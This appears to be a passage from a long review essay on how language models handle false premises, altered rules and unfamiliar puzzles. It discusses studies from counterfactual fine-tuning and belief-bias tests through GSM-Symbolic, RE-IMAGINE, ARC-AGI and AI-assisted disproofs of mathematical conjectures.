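When the premise and stored facts lead to different answers, a model that always relied on stored facts would score close to zero. A score of about 50% therefore suggests that the models either used the premise only some of the time or guessed. Yamin and colleagues describe the answers as switching between the premise and stored facts, but do not report how often the models relied on stored facts.

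Some of the questions are debatable. A language model generated the chains of events, and someone who hears that heavy rain expands deserts could still doubt that it is good for cactuses. One prompt also told the models to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", which arguably invited them to use what they knew about rain. The models had trouble with these questions, but this is weak evidence that GPT-5 cannot follow a false premise.

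### Why fine-tuning caused damage

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual examples with written reasoning. Its accuracy rose to about 90% when the premise added something new, but only slightly when the premise contradicted its existing knowledge. Similar training made a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, worse at questions with irrelevant premises.

To find out why, they trained small transformers from scratch on facts about an invented world. The training continued until the models could combine two facts that they had never seen together. The researchers then fine-tuned them on equal numbers of three kinds of question, which correspond to these real-world examples:

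- If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?
- If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?
- If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?

The models quickly learned to repeat the answer named in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer to the second question, Italy, but wrongly gives "Canada" for the third. The models did not learn when to ignore the premise, so their accuracy on questions with irrelevant premises stayed low throughout fine-tuning, even though those questions needed only facts the models already had.

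Any further training can make a model forget things, so the researchers also fine-tuned the original models to write out the steps of ordinary two-fact questions. Accuracy reached 100%, which suggests that the counterfactual task itself caused the damage. They suspect that training a model to override a stored fact also weakens that fact. When they instead mixed counterfactual examples into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on all three kinds of question. Transformers can evidently learn to override facts selectively, at least in a very simple world.

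The small models relied too much on the premise, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 seemed to rely too much on stored facts. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra training that developers give commercial models for factual accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but they could not test it on OpenAI's models.

### Logic problems about flying pigs

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models on logic problems, some of which had conclusions that contradict common knowledge. They wrote 1,800 of the problems, using nested categories such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, and took the rest from five existing collections. The prompt told the models to judge only whether the conclusion followed, regardless of whether the premises were true.

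On problems where the conclusion did follow, average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it didn't. The gap was 27 points on a collection of syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, but about four points on the researchers' own problems. The other four collections had no labels for which conclusions were true, so the researchers used the models' own answers to that question. In those collections, the problems with true conclusions may have differed in difficulty from those with false ones, which makes the gaps harder to interpret.

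The researchers also proposed a prompting method, Flag & Reason. They first ask the model whether the conclusion is factually correct, then give it the logic problem in a second prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent on syllogisms whose conclusions follow from the premises.

| Model | True conclusion | False conclusion | False conclusion with Flag & Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95.7 | 42.5 | 54.6 |
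| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.5 | 49.3 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.8 | 65.9 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 76.1 | 99.8 |
| o3-mini | 89.7 | 89.7 | 92.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 98.6 | 97.6 | 95.8 |

The last two are reasoning models, and they had almost no gap to begin with. Across all the collections, Flag & Reason cut the average gap from 14 points to seven and raised overall accuracy by four points. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on all the syllogisms fell from 95.5% to 84.1%. Asking both questions in a single prompt brought no improvement.

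In the researchers' own problems, the gap depended heavily on the type of argument. It was small for arguments of the form "if *p* then *q*; *p*; therefore *q*", but more than 30 points for "*p* or *q*; not *p*; therefore *q*". This partly supports Mowshowitz's 2023 suspicion that GPT-4 had trouble with negation. Longer arguments did not noticeably widen the gap, so the models were probably not just losing track of the steps.

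### Belief bias in people

People also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. For example, many people accept this argument: all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, therefore all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises allow for things that have petals but aren't flowers.

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the results of a classic 1983 experiment. The table shows how often people called an argument valid.

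| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

People's accuracy on valid arguments fell by 46 points when the conclusion was unbelievable. The drop was 47 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 21 for GPT-4o and at most one for the two reasoning models. The people and the models were given different arguments, so the comparison is rough, but some models were clearly less biased than the people in that experiment.

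People may reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions because they reason worse about them or because they are more reluctant to accept them. Accuracy on valid arguments alone cannot distinguish these explanations, since both would lower it. Reluctance would also raise accuracy on invalid arguments. Trippas and colleagues analyzed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that belief generally affected people's willingness to accept an argument, but not their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The effect also varied with people's reasoning ability.

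The 14-point gap that Joishy and colleagues report comes only from valid arguments, so it has the same problem. They also calculated how much more often each model answered "yes" to believable conclusions than to unbelievable ones:

bias = *P*(yes | believable) − *P*(yes | unbelievable).

The result was usually well above zero, so a tendency to reject false statements probably explains at least part of the gap. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition for language models that avoids this problem by scoring them on all four combinations of valid or invalid and plausible or implausible arguments.

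*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that belief bias in both people and models came mostly from accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Both did well on a simpler task with sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", where the correct ending was that seas are smaller than puddles. Belief had no significant effect on accuracy in that task. Even GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 could usually follow a false premise when the inference took only one step.

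### New rules for old mathematics problems

A false premise can also replace a mathematical rule. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two small Qwen2.5 models that they had trained with reinforcement learning on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro find the main rule in each test problem, invent a false replacement, and rewrite the problem and its solution. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on the ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones, while the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

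One of the rewritten problems asks how many divisors 12 has. Since 12 = 2² × 3¹, the normal method is to add one to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. The new rule is to add the results instead, which gives 3 + 2 = 5. The model found the right exponents but used the familiar rule and answered 6.

Other examples are less clear. One problem changes the order of operations so that subtraction comes before multiplication, and asks for (3*x* − 2)/(*x* − 2) when *x* is 0. The official answer is 3, because the top becomes 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the bottom is −2. The model answered 1, but treating 3*x* as a single term is natural and gives 1 under the new rule too.

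Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. Flawed problems are therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop, though the researchers did not measure whether the new versions were harder. They call one of the failures "definitive evidence" that the model matches patterns rather than reasoning flexibly. This goes too far, because the larger model followed the false rule in 41% of cases. The researchers also did not test versions of the models from before reinforcement learning on the rewritten problems, so the results do not show whether that training made the models less flexible.

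### From small models to those of 2026

Both Qwen models kept about 55% of their original score, so the larger one adapted to the new rules no better than the smaller one, relative to where each started. But results from two small models in one family are weak evidence about models many times their size.

Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) offer a better comparison in *CRiT-QA*. Their questions require combining two to four facts from supplied passages, such as who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. They had a language model rewrite the passages with invented facts, so that the film might have a fictional distributor with a fictional founder, and instructed the tested models to use only the passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 59.1% to 50.9%, a relative drop of 14%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 35.0% to 24.8%, a relative drop of 29%. In this test, the smaller model's result correctly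 indicated the direction of the effect on Gemini but overstated its relative size.

*MemoReason* tests a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, on questions about 100 Wikipedia passages in which the researchers replaced the names, dates and numbers with fictitious ones. Claude's overall accuracy fell from 95.7% on the original passages to 92.3% on the altered ones. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, it fell by 7.8 points, compared with 6.5 to 8.1 points for the eight other models. Claude's greater ability raised its scores on both versions but did not narrow this gap. More reasoning also did not close the overall gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high effort.

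A completely fictitious passage is unfamiliar to a model but contradicts little of what it knows, while a passage that mixes real names with false details contradicts more. When *MemoReason* varied the share of replaced details, accuracy was lowest when about half were replaced and partly recovered when everything was fictitious. This is good evidence that contradiction lowers accuracy beyond any effect of unfamiliarity.

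On the reasoning questions, only 1.0 to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers repeated the original fact. But that figure comes from the completely fictitious passages, where the invented names gave the models few cues to recall the original facts. Models may rely on stored facts more often when a question mentions Paris or asks for the divisors of 12. The companies released stronger models later in 2026, which may have smaller gaps.

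### Telling a refusal from a failure

Rejecting a false premise is often the right response. If a traveler writes that Paris is in Italy and asks which Italian visa to get, a good assistant will correct the mistake. Yun and colleagues mention two earlier tests that reward opposite behavior. CREPE tests whether a model detects and corrects a false assumption in a question, while IfQA requires the model to accept the assumption and answer accordingly. A model trained to correct mistakes might do well on CREPE and badly on IfQA.

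This is a reasonable defense for another of the rewritten mathematics problems, which defines speed as time divided by distance and asks for the speed of a car that travels 120 kilometers in two hours. The official answer is 1/60 km/h, although the unit should be hours per kilometer. A model that answers 60 km/h may have taken the definition for a mistake, as many people would. The defense is weaker for the logic problems, because the prompt said that it didn't matter whether the premises were true.

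An experiment can separate the possible causes by giving a model the same problem in three versions. The first uses nonsense words, so no stored fact can help or interfere. The second has a false premise without any explanation, and the third says that the premise is deliberately false. Each cause should produce a different pattern of scores:

| Cause of the errors | Nonsense words | False premise, unexplained | False premise, marked as deliberate |
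|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the reasoning | Low | Low | Low |
| It takes the premise for a mistake | High | Low | High |
| It cannot set its knowledge aside | High | Low | Low |

Asking the model to restate the premise and checking its working for corrections to the premise would also help. An answer such as "Paris is actually in France" suggests the model understood the premise and rejected it.

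Joishy and colleagues ran part of this experiment on syllogisms by replacing words such as "cat" with random letters. Accuracy was lower than with believable conclusions but higher than with unbelievable ones. Stored knowledge seems to have helped when the conclusion was believable and interfered when it was not, even though the models had instructions to ignore factual truth. This result best fits the last row of the table.

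The success of Flag & Reason complicates that reading. GPT-4o's accuracy on false conclusions rose from 76.1% to 99.8% when it first said whether the conclusion was true, so it must have been able to set its knowledge aside. Joishy and colleagues think the question about truth helps a model separate what it believes from what follows logically. The question may also just make it clearer that the user knows the conclusion is false and wants a judgment about the logic.

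## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models on altered and unfamiliar problems

The two reasoning models that Joishy and colleagues tested lost almost no accuracy when a conclusion contradicted common knowledge. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, about 18 months after GPT-4. If learning to reason at length in writing teaches a model methods that transfer to other problems, reasoning models should also do better than GPT-4 did on altered problems, and even on problems whose rules they haven't been given.

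### School mathematics with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models, including o1-preview and o1-mini, on altered problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, and set conditions on the variables so that, for example, a division would come out as a whole number. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each. The prompt included eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps.

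In Wu and colleagues' notation, this changes the question *x* and leaves the conditions *w* alone.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the model's 50 new scores, as one would expect if some of the originals had been in the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, and larger for small models such as Google's Gemma 2 9B. Changing the numbers in a question lowered scores more than changing the names.

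Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasize how much the scores varied between the 50 tests. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and those of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about 15. They write that a grade-school student with real understanding would not vary this much even when only the names changed. But chance alone produces a spread of this size. Suppose a student understands every problem and makes a careless mistake on one in five. The standard deviation of the student's score on 100 questions is

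√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or four points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The spread is therefore evidence that the models made mistakes, which their average scores had already shown, but not that they made them by matching patterns.

The lower averages for 21 of the 25 models are better evidence, though weaker than they first appear. If each model had an even chance of doing better on the originals, the odds against at least 21 doing so would be more than 2,000 to one. But that calculation assumes 25 independent results, and all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If the original numbers were slightly easier, nearly every model would do better on them, whether or not it had memorized anything. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose new numbers close to the old ones and found that the models' arithmetic held up over the wider range,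 so easier numbers are probably not the whole explanation.

### Longer problems and small kiwis

The researchers then made some of the problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $6 + $25 = $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. A second clause takes 25% off bills over $10, reducing the total to $18.

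Accuracy fell at an increasing rate as the researchers added clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider this consistent with pattern matching, since the number of reasoning steps rises only linearly. But they acknowledge that one clause can add more than one step. The original phone problem takes four operations and the version with a third price takes seven, so a steep drop is not surprising even for a solver with a sound method.

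Their best-known test adds a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy dropped for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and significantly for o1-preview. Adding eight solved versions of the same problem to the prompt, without the irrelevant clause, generally did not help.

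A student might subtract the five kiwis too, because school problems rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need. The mistake would then come from misreading the question. Subtracting them is still wrong, since small kiwis count towards the total, and o1-mini did so in written working that was otherwise correct. The test is good evidence that the reasoning models of 2024 still applied habits from ordinary school problems where they didn't belong.

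Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning". Such a broad claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's negligible drop in performance when the names and numbers in problems were changed.

### A word problem as a graph

Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, automated this kind of alteration and extended it to changes that contradict the original problem. The researchers work at Microsoft Research, as Bubeck did when he wrote the "Sparks" paper. Their program has four steps:

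1. A language model turns the word problem into a short computer program.
2. The researchers' software alters the program.
3. GPT-4o describes the alteration in English and adds it to the problem.
4. The altered program runs, and its output is the new correct answer.

To define the alterations, the researchers draw the program as a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. Suppose a woman collects 16 eggs, eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Arrows run from the first three quantities to the number of eggs left, and from there and from the price to her earnings:

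left = collected − eaten − baked

earnings = left × price

She sells nine eggs and earns $18. The graph shows whether an alteration can affect this answer, because changing or adding a quantity can change her earnings only if a path leads from that quantity to the earnings.

Xu and colleagues sort the alterations into three levels, inspired by Pearl's three levels of causal questions. The examples here apply these levels to the eggs.

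| Level | Alteration | Example | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | None | The original problem | $18 |
| 2. Mutate | New values | She collects 20 eggs and charges $3 | $39 |
| 2. Mutate | Useless information | Half of the eggs in the muffins are brown | $18 |
| 3. Imagine | Overwritten value | Assume that the muffins take five eggs | $16 |
| 3. Imagine | Added dependence | Assume that she also gives away two eggs | $14 |
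| 3. Imagine | Added condition | Assume that she bakes nothing if she collects more than 15 eggs | $26 |

At level 2, new numbers replace the old ones in the text. At level 3, the original text stays the same and the assumption comes at the end, so the solver has to notice that the muffins no longer take four eggs, even though that number is still in the text.

Most models got about 95% of the original GSM8K problems right. Changing the values in the problems lowered nearly every model's accuracy by around ten points. Adding irrelevant information lowered it less, especially for larger models, which conflicts somewhat with the kiwi results. One possible reason is that Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote their clauses to look relevant, while Xu and colleagues generated theirs automatically. Accuracy was lowest at level 3.

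The ten-point drop is larger than GPT-4o's negligible drop in Mirzadeh and colleagues' test. Some of the difference may come from how the two groups chose their numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues stayed close to the original ranges, while Xu and colleagues drew whole numbers at random and checked mainly that each number and the final answer kept the same type and sign. Xu and colleagues' numbers could therefore be less convenient, which makes the arithmetic harder.

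### Whether the third level is just longer

A level-3 problem usually takes one more step than the original, so Xu and colleagues compared problems by the number of operations in their solutions. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was still clearly lower on level-3 problems with three operations than on original problems with seven, so length cannot be the main cause of the drop. Faulty questions cannot be the main cause either. When people checked samples of the altered problems, they found that between 0 and 6.7% of each type were unclear or had a wrong answer, and the level-3 scores remained lower even when the researchers counted all of these as correct.

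The programming tests make a cleaner comparison. In CRUXEval, models predict what each of 800 short Python functions returns. Xu and colleagues altered these functions, for example by reversing an operator or swapping the two branches of a condition. In one version, they edited the code directly. In the other, they left the code unchanged and described the edit after it, so the model had to imagine the edited function. Accuracy fell in both versions, but more in the second. Both require the same calculation, so the additional drop must come from having to apply a revision to something already stated.

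This is closer to Wu and colleagues' changed rules than anything in *GSM-Symbolic* is, because the model has to discard some of the information in the problem. But it is not a causal counterfactual, because the problem includes every quantity. Amit Sharma, one of the RE-IMAGINE researchers, later worked with Vashishtha on the programs that hide a value.

In the main experiment, the prompt included eight solved GSM8K problems, none of which ended with an assumption. Most models did much better on the altered problems when the prompt included both original and altered examples. As with base-9 addition, the models had failed partly because they didn't use an ability they had.

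o1, the newest model that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail, was more robust than the others. It also did best on a smaller, 50-question test of necessity (whether an outcome would have failed to occur without a certain cause) and sufficiency (whether introducing the cause would have produced the outcome). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were among the worst. But even the strongest models had trouble when the researchers combined several alterations in one problem. On the causal benchmark CLadder, the best model from each family scored roughly 20% lower on level-3 questions than on the originals.

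### Stated rules and later models

Several newer tests resemble parts of Wu and colleagues' study, though none repeats all eleven tasks, and their results are mixed. OpenAI's o3-mini kept its accuracy on syllogisms with false conclusions, but the small models that Chen and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning lost nearly half their accuracy when a false rule replaced a mathematical one. The models differ greatly in ability, and the tasks are also very different. A syllogism with a false conclusion uses ordinary logic, while a false rule for counting divisors requires the solver to interrupt a well-practiced procedure at the right step.

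Chen and colleagues recommend that every serious evaluation include problems in which a stated rule conflicts with a memorized one. This is sensible because changing the numbers or writing new questions does not create such a conflict. These tests do not show how much accuracy would drop for the large reasoning models of late 2026 on a rotated map or a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped.

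### Puzzles that do not state the rule

In the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet devised, the solver has to discover an unfamiliar rule from examples instead of being told it. A puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver then has to apply that rule to a new grid. In a simple case, every blue shape might slide right until it reaches a wall, while red shapes stay put. Guessing is very unlikely to work because every square of the answer has to be correct.

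*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the test in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Independent teams also raised the winning score in an annual competition for programs that run offline, from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the example grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) divides the task into exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI models scored below 1% at launch.

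By the end of the year, scores depended heavily on what information the model retained between moves. The standard setup keeps any notes the model writes for itself but discards the rest of its reasoning. The adapted setup keeps the earlier reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
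| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best on the standard setup, with 81.2% in Faisal's account and 79% in Mowshowitz's.

### Memory and credit

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues from the 37-point difference for GPT-6 Astra that the setup deserves the credit. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.) The setup certainly matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports what the same two changes did for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

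The adapted setup contains no information about the games. It only lets a model keep using what it has already worked out, as a human player would. By contrast, the code that helped GPT-4 with rearranged alphabets turned unfamiliar letters into familiar numbers. Bubeck thought in 2023 that a lack of memory was the main thing separating GPT-4 from full AGI. The ARC-AGI-3 results support him at least to the extent that memory within a task makes a very large difference.

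ARC Prize also varied how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned before each move. On the standard setup, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted setup, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every effort level from medium up. A likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct much of it at every move, and more effort partly makes up for the loss. The standard score is still better for comparing companies' models, because they all take the test under the same conditions.

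### What the scores show about new rules

A model that could only apply rules from its training text would fail ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra succeeded, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so it didn't succeed by trying everything. This is strong evidence that the models of late 2026 can infer rules that nobody has described to them and use those rules to plan.

Performance on ARC-AGI games is not evidence about the default-counterfactual gap. In base-9 addition or on a rotated map, a well-practiced rule competes with the new one. An ARC-AGI game has no usual version, so the model has no habit to suppress. A test could combine the difficulty of learning an unfamiliar game with that of overriding a habit by letting a model master a game and then changing what one of the controls does.

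Practice may also explain some of the progress. The games and puzzles are new, but they all use the same few basic ideas, and developers can train on published examples. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A model that small has very little general knowledge, so a system can score fairly well by specializing in this kind of puzzle. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model that did well on both tests.

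### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver can also get an ARC-AGI puzzle right with a rule that the puzzle's designer didn't intend. If the blue shape is the largest in every example, "move the largest shape" fits as well as "move the blue shape". The two rules give the same answer unless the largest shape in the final grid is a different color. The letter-string puzzles had the same ambiguity, but the alternative rule usually produced a visibly different answer.

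The games in ARC-AGI-3 reduce this problem because a player has to use the same mechanics again on later levels, where an accidental rule will often fail. ARC Prize also examined what GPT-6 Astra wrote while it played. The model wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the current position. In one game it recorded the direction of a central hub and the length of each moving part, then listed what each control did to them.

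These notes make it more likely that GPT-6 Astra won by understanding the mechanics, but they are selected examples from the organization that runs the test. It is harder for outsiders to check what the model relied on in the adapted setup, where its score was almost perfect, because that setup preserves reasoning that ARC Prize describes as opaque.

Gary Marcus, who called the "Sparks" paper a press release in 2023, is more favorable in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He calls the system impressive and is pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models, an approach he had recommended for years. He considers the key question to be how robust this ability is, and says that nobody outside OpenAI knows. As he did with GPT-4, he complains that the public knows little about how the system works, and he adds that enthusiasts got to try it early while skeptics did not.

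### Easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, all at Google, tested robustness on much simpler material in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 groups of four: an original and three variants with different wording, objects or layouts, as Faisal explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026).

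The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%.

These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also needed what the researchers call "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in a model that can do advanced mathematics. The selection distorts the results less for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not one of the five.

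The exam also contains little counterfactual reasoning. Only two of the 136 groups are about causes and hypothetical situations. None is about structural analogies, although the researchers had planned a category for them. Eight groups are closer to Wu and colleagues' tasks because they require following rules for manipulating symbols regardless of what the symbols normally mean. Another 13 require following instructions that go against a model's natural way of responding.

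### Errors of sight and errors of reasoning

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. If that share also holds for the five best models, other mistakes affect only about 1% of their individual answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which makes sense if they misread the picture before they start reasoning, for example by seeing three steaming mugs where there are four.

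*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger visual weakness in models from earlier in the year. Its test has 17 kinds of task with five questions each, including counting tangled loops and separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, answered nine of the 85 questions correctly, and Claude Fable 5 answered three, both at their highest effort settings. Some of the difficulty may come from keeping track of what has already been counted, rather than from vision alone.

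A model can fail in these ways and still score high on ARC-AGI. The puzzles look visual to a person, but models usually receive each grid as rows of numbers, so they don't have to recognize anything in a picture.

### Peak ability and consistency

A model can be capable of answering a question and still not do so every time, because it normally chooses each token partly at random and a different early choice can lead to a different answer. If it gets a question right with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, then in *k* attempts

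*P*(right at least once) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

*P*(right every time) = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.5 and four attempts, the model will be right at least once 94% of the time but right every time only 6% of the time. Kelly and colleagues report similar gaps for all 18 models, from 7.6 points for the most reliable to 80.1 for the least. The five best models each answered at least one question correctly in every group, so they evidently had most of the necessary competence, though a model can also guess a number such as four by luck.

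The same arithmetic helps interpret the drop from about 97% to 86%. A model that is right 96 to 98% of the time will get four answers in a row right 85 to 92% of the time, even if the variants don't affect its accuracy. The best models scored close to that, so occasional slips could explain most of the drop without the variants having misled them as a transparent bag misled GPT-3.5.

Which of the two measures matters more depends on whether someone can recognize a correct answer. A mathematician can discard 99 failed proofs and keep the one that a proof checker accepts, but a company that lets a model process invoices unattended bears the consequences of every mistake.

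## New mathematics and the test Bubeck proposed in 2023

A proof of an open problem can't be in a model's training data, because nobody has written one yet, and others can check whether it is correct. In his March 2023 interview with Microsoft Research, Bubeck said that proving theorems people did not know how to prove would be "a very clean and clear demonstration" of producing new knowledge. GPT-4 could not do this, but he thought it plausible, though not certain, that a later model would.

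Bubeck also imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, using concepts that no human could understand. The proof would be written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He guessed that the hypothesis would then count as proven, but wondered whether this was what people had wanted.

### GPT-5 and the size of a step

By November 2025 Bubeck was working at OpenAI, where he and others collected cases of scientists using GPT-5. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) report four new mathematical results, which they call "modest in scope". The results concern problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, algorithms that must act before they have all their input, patterns in branching networks, and networks that change over time. In all four cases people worked with GPT-5 and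 verified the mathematics themselves.

The paper's first experiment is a rediscovery, but it gives a clear picture of what GPT-5 could do alone. It concerns gradient descent, a standard method for finding the lowest point of a function *f* by repeatedly stepping downhill:

*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *η*∇*f*(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>).

Here ∇*f* is the slope and *η* sets the size of the step. Bubeck chose a recent paper on when each step lowers *f* by no more than the step before. For smooth, bowl-shaped functions, the first version of the paper proved that this always happens if *η* is at most 1/*L*, where *L* limits how fast the slope can change, and that it can fail if *η* is above 1.75/*L*. The second version proved that it always happens for *η* up to 1.75/*L*.

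Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the result. After 17 and a half minutes it had a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/*L*. If *D*<sub>*k*</sub> is the drop in *f* at step *k* and *g*<sub>*k*</sub> is the slope there, the proof combines three standard inequalities to get

*D*<sub>*k*</sub> − *D*<sub>*k*+1</sub> ≥ (3/(2*L*) − *η*) ‖*g*<sub>*k*+1</sub> − *g*<sub>*k*</sub>‖².

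When *η* is at most 1.5/*L*, the right-hand side can't be negative, so the drops never grow.

Bubeck checked the proof and looked through the model's reasoning to make sure it had not found the second version online. He estimated that most experts would have needed a few days to get this far. GPT-5 did not reach the best answer, 1.75/*L*, but unreleased OpenAI models that could reason for hours did so without seeing either version.

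Another case in the paper resembles GPT-4's trouble with base 9, where worked examples brought out an ability that a description alone had not. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation about waves around a rotating black hole, and it wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial ones. In a new session, Lupsasca first posed the same problem for empty space, which GPT-5 Pro solved. It then answered the original question correctly. Lupsasca knew the first answer was wrong from having already worked out the symmetries, but a researcher working on an open problem might have believed it.

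### Two conjectures that were false

A row of *n* points on a flat surface, spaced one unit apart, has *n* − 1 pairs that are exactly one unit apart, and a suitable grid has somewhat more. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs grows only barely faster than *n*, meaning that for any *ε* above zero, it eventually stays below *n*<sup>1+*ε*</sup>. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and The Decoder reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Because the conjecture is about growth, the disproof had to cover larger and larger sets of points rather than a single arrangement.

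Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how the model disproved the conjecture. It was an ordinary language model with no special training in mathematics, and it used no mathematical software. It listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and tried them until one worked. Everything it needed was in the published literature, but the crucial technique came from a distant branch of mathematics. Most mathematicians had not looked for a disproof because they believed the conjecture. One had begun the same approach but gave up when it became too complicated.

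Wiblin was unsure how impressed to be because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing it had used on other problems without success. He also saw no flash of insight in the model's reasoning, though he noted that people usually solve mathematical problems methodically too.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about maps that move points using only addition and multiplication of their coordinates. For example, one such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another undoes it by sending (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a map of the same kind can always undo the original.

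Checking a counterexample requires calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which makes the map impossible to undo. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

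### The Riemann hypothesis

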